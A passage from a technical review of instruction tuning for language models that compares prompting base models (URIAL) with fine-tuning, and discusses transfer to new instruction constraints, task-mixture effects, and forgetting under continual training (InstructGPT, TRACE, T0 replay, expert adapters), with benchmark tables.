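This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. At every position, the base model was given the chat model's answer up to that point, so the test shows that it can continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. A few changed tokens can also matter a great deal, since one wrong step in a calculation spoils the result even if the rest of the text is the same.

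Lin and colleagues therefore tried prompting the base models directly. Their prompt, URIAL, describes how a helpful assistant behaves and gives three questions with carefully styled answers. It is 1,011 tokens long and the same for every request. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT graded safety.

| Average score (1–5) | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
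|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the frozen model with its three examples scored higher than the tuned version. Much of this gain came from the style of the examples. Ordinary examples with plain answers raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 2.90 to 3.18, while the restyled ones raised it to 4.33. Lin and colleagues modelled the style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which also did the grading. They found that human judgements agreed with 87.8% of the GPT-based comparisons between answers. They still recommend tuning for programming, mathematics and agent tasks.

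### What examples leave out

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
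| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues had used, URIAL was competitive on first answers. With the newer models it was more than a point behind, and on answers to follow-up questions it was often three or four points behind.

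Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well under any settings, so part of the benefit of tuning is that users don't have to find the right ones.

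When Zhao and colleagues added examples from SkillMix, a high-quality instruction dataset, first answers stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Choosing the extra examples by trial raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. When the team shuffled the three URIAL answers so that each followed the wrong question, the score dropped to 5.69, lower than with no examples.

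The official tuned models had far more training data than any prompt can hold, so those comparisons favour tuning. Zhao and colleagues also gave both methods the same SkillMix examples. For first answers with Mistral 7B, prompting and fine-tuning performed equally well with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting at 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match it.

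Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, and the fine-tuned models kept improving with more data. Every SkillMix example is a single question with a single answer, so these models got better at a kind of conversation they had never trained on. With the same examples in the input instead, the models handled follow-ups worse than with no examples, apparently because they copied the one-answer pattern. Adding follow-ups to the URIAL examples and three two-part SkillMix examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.71, about halfway to the fine-tuned model's score.

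### Measuring how much a model still has to learn

Both sides of this dispute have evidence, partly because nobody had defined how much tuning counts as merely drawing an ability out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. The hypothesis in their title holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that later tuning mostly teaches it a format. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

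C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

A prompt, an adapter and a fine-tuning dataset all count as part of such a program, so one can compare their sizes in bits. The URIAL prompt is only about 2 kilobytes, since it has 1,011 tokens and each takes about 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the open models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 to build programs of many sizes for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks, but reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers had trained the models further, programs several orders of magnitude smaller reached the same performance.

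This helps explain the earlier results. A short prompt gets a base model much of the way to good performance, but the remaining improvement takes much more information, which instruction tuning stores in the weights once so that users don't have to supply it each time. Nobody can compute the shortest program, however, so the programs the team found give only an upper limit on its length. Mathematics and instruction following are also standard parts of later training, so the models may have practised these tasks directly, and the result doesn't show that the training helped with unseen tasks.

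### How far transfer reaches in newer models

Instruction following offers a direct test, because a program can check whether an answer meets a constraint such as having at most ten sentences. IFEval uses 25 kinds of constraint like this. By mid-2025 many models scored over 80% on it, including some with as few as 2 billion weights, which was unexpected given the results of FLAN's small models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of constraint. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, both strong models at the time, scored under 50% on it. Tülu 3 8B, an open instruction-tuned model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

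Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models overfit to the familiar constraints, but they also chose the new constraints to be hard, so part of the gap must come from difficulty. One new constraint requires two statements for every question throughout the answer.

They then trained an earlier version of Tülu with reinforcement learning on the IFEval constraints and 29 other kinds of constraint. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, partly because the training included that test's own constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, which is transfer because none of the IFBench constraints were in the training data. The training constraints did cover the same broad skills, such as counting, copying and formatting.

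Two smaller experiments show how narrow the learning can be. In one, models trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested on limits between 1 and 20 consistently did worse than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a range wider than the test's worked as well or better. The other experiment left out one category of constraint from training at a time. Leaving out the constraints on length or keywords hurt the most, and leaving out those on capital letters or layout made almost no difference. This is weak evidence of transfer from the other categories, because the model already scored 82.9 on capital letters and 94.2 on layout before training, compared with 68.6 on length, and had little left to learn there.

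Other studies find that transfer is strongest close to the training data. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) trained models on one benchmark in one language, then tested them on every other combination of four benchmarks and 11 languages. The average effect was positive, and it was most reliable when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. A change in how a problem is written can hinder transfer more than a change of language. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models trained only on symbolic versions of a task generally failed to apply the procedure to other versions.

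### Which tasks to train on

*A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) shows why the results from FLAN and its successors don't imply that developers should train on every task they have, though developers have often read them that way. Siboni and Rostami had GPT-5-mini write eight types of question about 110 research papers on how the brain controls movement, including definitions, questions that combine several facts, and requests to criticise a study's methods. Each training run used 6,000 examples split equally among some of these types, never including the target type. In 751 runs, they trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion. The models' developers had already instruction-tuned them, so the experiment measures what more instruction data adds.

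Training Qwen3-32B on all seven other task types barely helped, raising accuracy from 20% to 22% on questions that combine facts and from 7% to 8% on critiques. When Siboni and Rostami dropped the harmful types but kept the number of examples the same, accuracy reached 34% and 16%. Most of the harm to the fact-combining questions came from training on critiques. Replacing an average type with critiques lowered accuracy on these questions by 9.7 points.

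Training on definitions raised accuracy on the fact-combining questions by 5.3 points compared with an average type, but adding those questions to the training data lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

For Qwen3-32B, the choice of types in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, and the number of types explained 11%. Accuracy can rise with the number of tasks even when some of them do harm. Suppose three types change the target score by +6, +4 and −4 points, and the effects add up. The average type adds 2 points, so larger mixtures do better on average. But training on all three adds 6 points, while training on only the first two adds 10. Similarly, FLAN's rising curve shows that the average cluster helped, but sentiment analysis, the one cluster that didn't, may not have been worth including.

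Picking the training tasks that most resemble the target didn't work well either. Siboni and Rostami compared this method with selection by measured effects, using the fact-combining questions and the critiques as targets on both large models. Selection by resemblance was 3 to 10 points worse, and in half of the eight cases they examined, it included the task type that harmed the target most. This is compatible with the other evidence that near tasks transfer best, since a general measure of resemblance between texts can miss how close a language or a constraint is to the target.

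These results depend on an automatic score that counts an answer as right if its meaning is close enough to a reference that GPT-5-mini wrote. Some of the gain probably comes from the form of the answers. When the team looked only at one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained and two others disappeared or reversed. A smaller mixture also contains more examples of each type, which might help by itself.

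The measured effects were similar across model sizes. A mixture chosen with the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 beat training on everything in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models. Using only 24 short training runs, which took about 22 hours on one graphics processor, was enough to choose a mixture nearly as well as with the full set of runs. The effects varied much more with the documents used. Those measured on a smaller collection of cancer research abstracts agreed only weakly with those from the movement papers, so a developer with new documents would have to measure them again.

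## What generality does instruction tuning fail to restore?

Instruction tuning can improve a model on tasks it never trained on, but it also changes the weights, which can damage other abilities. Levine and colleagues object that however many tasks a model is tuned on, it may forget abilities that are far enough from all of them, and that adding a task later may mean retraining on every task. A frozen model avoids both problems. Levine and colleagues argued these points without measuring them, but other teams' experiments test both.

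### Abilities far from the training tasks

OpenAI ran into the loss of distant abilities when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow customers' requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired contractors.
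2. Contractors ranked several answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences.
3. The team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and covered a wide range of requests. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning also lowered several benchmark scores. These are results for the 175-billion-weight models, with a few worked examples in the input except where the table notes otherwise:

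| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL | After RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, some unanswerable (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that require counting or comparing facts (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
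| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The model in the last column was also trained to predict passages from GPT-3's original pretraining data, eight for every answer it wrote. The extra training doubled the training time and hardly changed how people rated the answers. It recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2, about three quarters of the loss on translation and on DROP with examples, but only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP without examples.

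When Ouyang and colleagues instead raised the penalty on KL divergence to 100 times its usual strength in the 1.3-billion-weight model, the performance losses remained and the reward fell considerably. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, which don't exercise all the abilities that pretraining text does.

Some of the loss on DROP came from the form of the answers. Without examples in the prompt, the model scored nearly 12 points below GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, but with examples it scored slightly above, so it could still do the task when shown what an answer should look like. DROP is scored by overlap with a short reference answer such as "25 to 44", which penalises a model that has learned to reply in full sentences. Reinforcement learning did more lasting harm, leaving the model 7.5 points below GPT-3 even with examples.

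Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. People rated the resulting models about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. Classification and question answering make up much of those datasets but were only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming were about 57% of requests. A collection of dozens of datasets can therefore leave out most of what people want from a model.

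### When instruction data makes answers worse

Instruction tuning can also make open-ended answers less accurate. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 and other base models on instruction sets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, using both full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA. GPT-4 and human experts judged the models' answers to open-ended requests. Llama 2 models with a LoRA trained on 1,000 examples gave more factual and more useful answers than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general instructions beat a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical instructions.

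To find out why, the team compared each tuned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. With LoRA, the two differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, so tuning had changed how sentences began and the base model's knowledge supplied the rest. Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities more, and throughout the sentence. Many of the wrong words in the fully fine-tuned models' answers came from training examples on similar topics. Models trained on long, detailed answers sometimes began correctly and then made up details, apparently because they had learned to write answers of that length. Simplifying the training answers reduced these errors.

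Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning on open datasets adds no knowledge and that full fine-tuning damages the knowledge a model already has. Their comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because they used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a rate that suits LoRA may be too high for training every weight. Biderman and colleagues found little forgetting under either method with a data mixture of the same size, although they used multiple-choice tests, which would miss invented details in a long answer. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues tested only single replies, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B beat all the models they had tuned. They attribute its lead to reinforcement learning or better data, so the limits they found may not apply to a developer with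 more resources.

Later comparisons of base and tuned models, such as Harmon's and the one in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, mostly show gains from tuning, though Qwen3-8B got worse at a set of reasoning puzzles when its developers tuned it. Developers now tune on much more mathematics, code and reasoning than FLAN or T0 included, which may be one reason the usual benchmarks show so little loss. Abilities that differ greatly from what this training data covers probably also differ greatly from what the benchmarks test.

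### Adding tasks one at a time

Levine and colleagues' worry about adding tasks was partly right. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) took T0, a model already trained on 50 datasets, and taught it eight writing tasks in turn, including simplifying text, writing haiku, answering questions about COVID-19 from memory and writing tweets in the style of a given author. Luo and colleagues later took their five tasks from these eight.

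In trials with one new task at a time, training on the new task alone badly damaged T0's performance on its 12 held-out datasets. Mixing in 0.25% of the data from each earlier task almost prevented the damage, and 1% prevented it. The model learned the new task equally well in every case. The team then trained an 11-billion-weight T0 on all eight tasks in sequence, with 1% replay:

| Test | Before | After all eight tasks | Trained on that task alone |
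|---|---|---|---|
| T0's 50 training datasets | 54.2 | 53.7 | – |
| T0's 12 held-out datasets | 65.6 | 64.4 | – |
| Headlines that obey a constraint (%) | 35.9 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| Haiku | 31.6 | 65.8 | 63.9 |
| COVID-19 questions | 46.0 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

The model kept nearly its full score on the held-out datasets even though the team replayed none of their data. A 3-billion-weight version that learned the tasks in reverse order ended with similar scores, so the order mattered little.

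Replaying 1% of each old dataset can make old examples a third of the training data. Each dataset contributes up to 100,000 examples, so 1% of 50 datasets is up to 50,000 old examples alongside 100,000 new ones. Training on all 51 datasets in full would take up to 5.1 million examples, 34 times as many as those 150,000. The developer doesn't need to repeat the original tuning, but does need to have kept some of its data. Scialom and colleagues also tried LAMOL, in which the model writes its own examples of old tasks. The 3-billion-weight T0's held-out average fell from 48.2 to 33.6 with LAMOL, but only to 46.6 with replay of real examples.

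Scialom and colleagues credit pretraining, rather than instruction tuning, for T0's ability to learn the eight tasks and retain them. A 3-billion-weight T5 without instruction tuning did about as well, while a model of the same size with random starting weights could barely learn the tasks at all. The researchers tested old abilities only on tasks like those T0 was built for, so the experiment doesn't show whether T0 had lost other abilities that T5 had.

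### Does earlier instruction tuning soften later forgetting?

Luo and colleagues trained on their five writing tasks without replay, and compared two base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Alpaca is LLaMA after training on 52,000 general instructions, and BLOOMZ is BLOOM after training on many instructed tasks. These are the scores before the first task and after the fifth:

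| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 37.27 → 24.05 | 58.73 → 40.38 | 41.36 → 27.62 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.29 → 29.88 | 60.11 → 53.68 | 44.47 → 37.61 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 29.42 → 24.83 | 52.79 → 47.76 | 38.25 → 31.55 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.08 → 25.61 | 59.15 → 49.24 | 48.79 → 33.05 |

Alpaca started only slightly ahead of LLaMA and finished far ahead. It also did better on the new tasks, so it didn't forget less by learning less. For example, its score for writing explanations rose from 52.66 to 70.49, while LLaMA's rose from 50.72 to 54.22. Part of Alpaca's advantage may come from the wording of the inputs. Luo and colleagues began every training example with the same general instruction that Alpaca's developers had used, so Alpaca had less to adjust to.

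BLOOMZ lost more than BLOOM on all three measures. Training on the five tasks shrank the lead that instruction tuning had given it from 10.5 points to 1.5 in reading and from 6.4 points to 1.5 in reasoning. The new training removed most of what instruction tuning had added, a pattern Padmanabhan and colleagues also found. Instruction tuning may reduce later forgetting, as in Alpaca, but the abilities it adds can be among the first a model loses.

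Continuing to train on general instructions helps a little. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 of Alpaca's examples into the five tasks, LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7 to 30. Without those examples, it fell to 26.8.

### TRACE

The chat models in *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already been through their developers' full tuning, but training them on eight more tasks in sequence damaged them badly. The benchmark has 5,000 training examples for each task. The tasks are classifying opinions in Chinese posts, classifying opinions in statements by the US central bank, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions, solving two kinds of arithmetic problem and simplifying German news.

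The team compared full fine-tuning, a single LoRA trained on all the tasks in turn, and full fine-tuning with replay. The replay data consisted of 10% of the earlier tasks' examples and some general instructions. For comparison, they also gave the unchanged models six worked examples of each task in the input. These are the results for Llama 2 13B Chat:

| Model | Average on the eight tasks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning puzzles | Knowledge (MMLU) | Questions in 11 languages |
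|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with examples | 41.9 | 43.1 | 49.7 | 54.6 | 27.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.9 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| One LoRA for all tasks | 28.0 | 24.7 | 39.0 | 50.6 | 26.9 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 56.6 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

The paper's abstract gives 28.8% as the starting score in mathematics, but the drop is large on either figure. With replay, the model scored best on the eight tasks and forgot none of them, but it still lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics. The model trained with LoRA kept more of that ability but forgot far more of the eight tasks, because each new task overwrote the same small module.

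Much of the collapse comes from the two arithmetic tasks, whose training answers are numbers with no working. A model that has learned to write only the number does badly on GSM8K problems, which take several steps. Replaying those tasks gives the model more practice in skipping the steps. Scialom and colleagues' replay worked better partly because it drew on 50 datasets and the held-out tests resembled those datasets.

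Wang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that reasoning scores rose after training on the science task, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the others. They then had GPT-4 explain the reasoning behind every training answer, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the result. The model scored about 16% on GSM8K, against 3.5% after ordinary full fine-tuning and 26.1% before any training. This run used only 500 examples per task, so some of the improvement over full fine-tuning may come from training less. The model scored 46.6 on the eight tasks, close to the 48.7 from full fine-tuning on ten times as many examples.

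The tuned models also followed instructions less well. GPT-4 compared replies from the tuned and original models, and rated the tuned models' replies worse for all three methods, with LoRA's the worst. The safety of the replies hardly changed.

Researchers still use TRACE with newer models. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs it on three instruction-tuned models, including Qwen3-8B, and treats preserving their ability to follow instructions as the practical goal. It uses training on all eight tasks together as an upper bound, since a developer adding tasks one by one wouldn't have all the data at once. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (2026) tests general abilities after the sequence with and without examples in the input, which can help distinguish a lost ability from one the model still shows when given examples.

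### Separate experts for separate tasks

Training a model on all the tasks together does not always give the best results. In the TRACE experiments with 500 examples per task, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 52.3 after joint training, while separate copies, each fine-tuned on one task, averaged 57.6. Learning one task evidently interfered with learning others.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, compared separate modules with a multi-task model on tasks that neither had trained on. They froze the 3-billion-weight T5 from which the smaller T0 was made and trained 296 adapters, which they called experts, each using one prompt template from one of 36 datasets.

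To choose an expert for a new task, the system stores 100 training examples from each one. It takes 32 inputs from the new task, finds the most similar stored example for each and uses the expert that comes up most often. The inputs need no labels, but they must all come from the same task. The table gives average scores on three groups of datasets:

| Model | 11 unseen datasets (choosing an answer) | 8 unseen datasets (writing an answer) | The 36 training datasets |
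|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion weights | 51.4 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Best single expert | 54.6 | 44.8 | – |
| Expert chosen by similarity | 53.5 | 32.6 | 57.7 |
| Best expert for each dataset | 63.4 | 51.7 | 60.5 |
| T0, 11 billion weights | 60.8 | – | 50.0 |

An expert trained with one template for Cosmos QA, a set of commonsense questions, beat a model trained on the whole collection by 3.2 points, and also led by 1.3 points on 13 BIG-Bench tasks. This shouldn't happen if generality comes from the number of training tasks.

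This result is weaker than it looks, because Jang and colleagues picked the best expert by its scores on the 11 test datasets, and only 7 of the 296 experts beat T0. The Cosmos QA expert's lead comes entirely from three datasets that test choosing how a text continues, where it scored 12 to 17 points higher than T0. On the other eight, it averaged about a point lower. T0 also did poorly on several of these, scoring near chance on the hardest entailment questions. The expert that was best at writing answers had trained on summaries of conversations, and it scored 9 points below T0 on the 11 datasets, which involve choosing an answer.

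Choosing an expert by similarity is the fairer test because it doesn't use the test scores. Experts chosen this way beat T0 by 2 points on the unseen datasets with fixed options but lost by 5 points on those that require writing. Picking the best expert for each dataset would have gained 12 points over the smaller T0, but that requires first scoring every expert on the new task.

The rising curves for FLAN and T0 show that an extra training task helps on average. Jang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but show that a good match between one training task and the new task can help more than hundreds of additional tasks. Training on many tasks is then partly insurance for a developer who doesn't know what users will ask. Siboni and Rostami similarly found, in much newer models, that dropping the harmful task types beat training on all of them. Jang and colleagues acknowledge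 that larger models may have more capacity for many tasks, and they trained no experts for an 11-billion-weight model.

The experts have a mixed record on unseen tasks, as D Souza and colleagues' adapters for Llama 2 did. The experts' advantage is clearer on tasks they were trained on. The system scored 10 points higher than the smaller T0 on the 36 training datasets, and it picked an expert from the right dataset for 280 of the 296 templates. When Jang and colleagues added experts for Scialom and colleagues' eight tasks, the average on the 36 datasets didn't change, and the average on the 11 unseen datasets fell by only 0.15 points. The system scored 55.6 on the eight new tasks, against 54.5 for the 3-billion-weight T0 that Scialom and colleagues had trained with replay. Adding the experts required no old training data beyond the stored examples. Levine and colleagues expected this advantage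 from frozen weights, but it takes storage. Each expert has about 100 million weights, so 296 of them hold nearly 30 billion, ten times as many as the model they are added to.

Requests that combine two tasks are harder to handle with separate experts. Jang and colleagues tested instructions to summarise an English text and translate the summary. They fully fine-tuned separate copies of a multilingual T5 on summarisation and on translation into each of five languages, then added each copy's weight changes to the original model. The merged models averaged 12.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 9.7 for a multi-task model trained on both skills. They scored higher in four of the five languages, including Korean and Japanese, but lower in Chinese. Scores were low for both approaches, and the researchers chose which experts to merge by hand.
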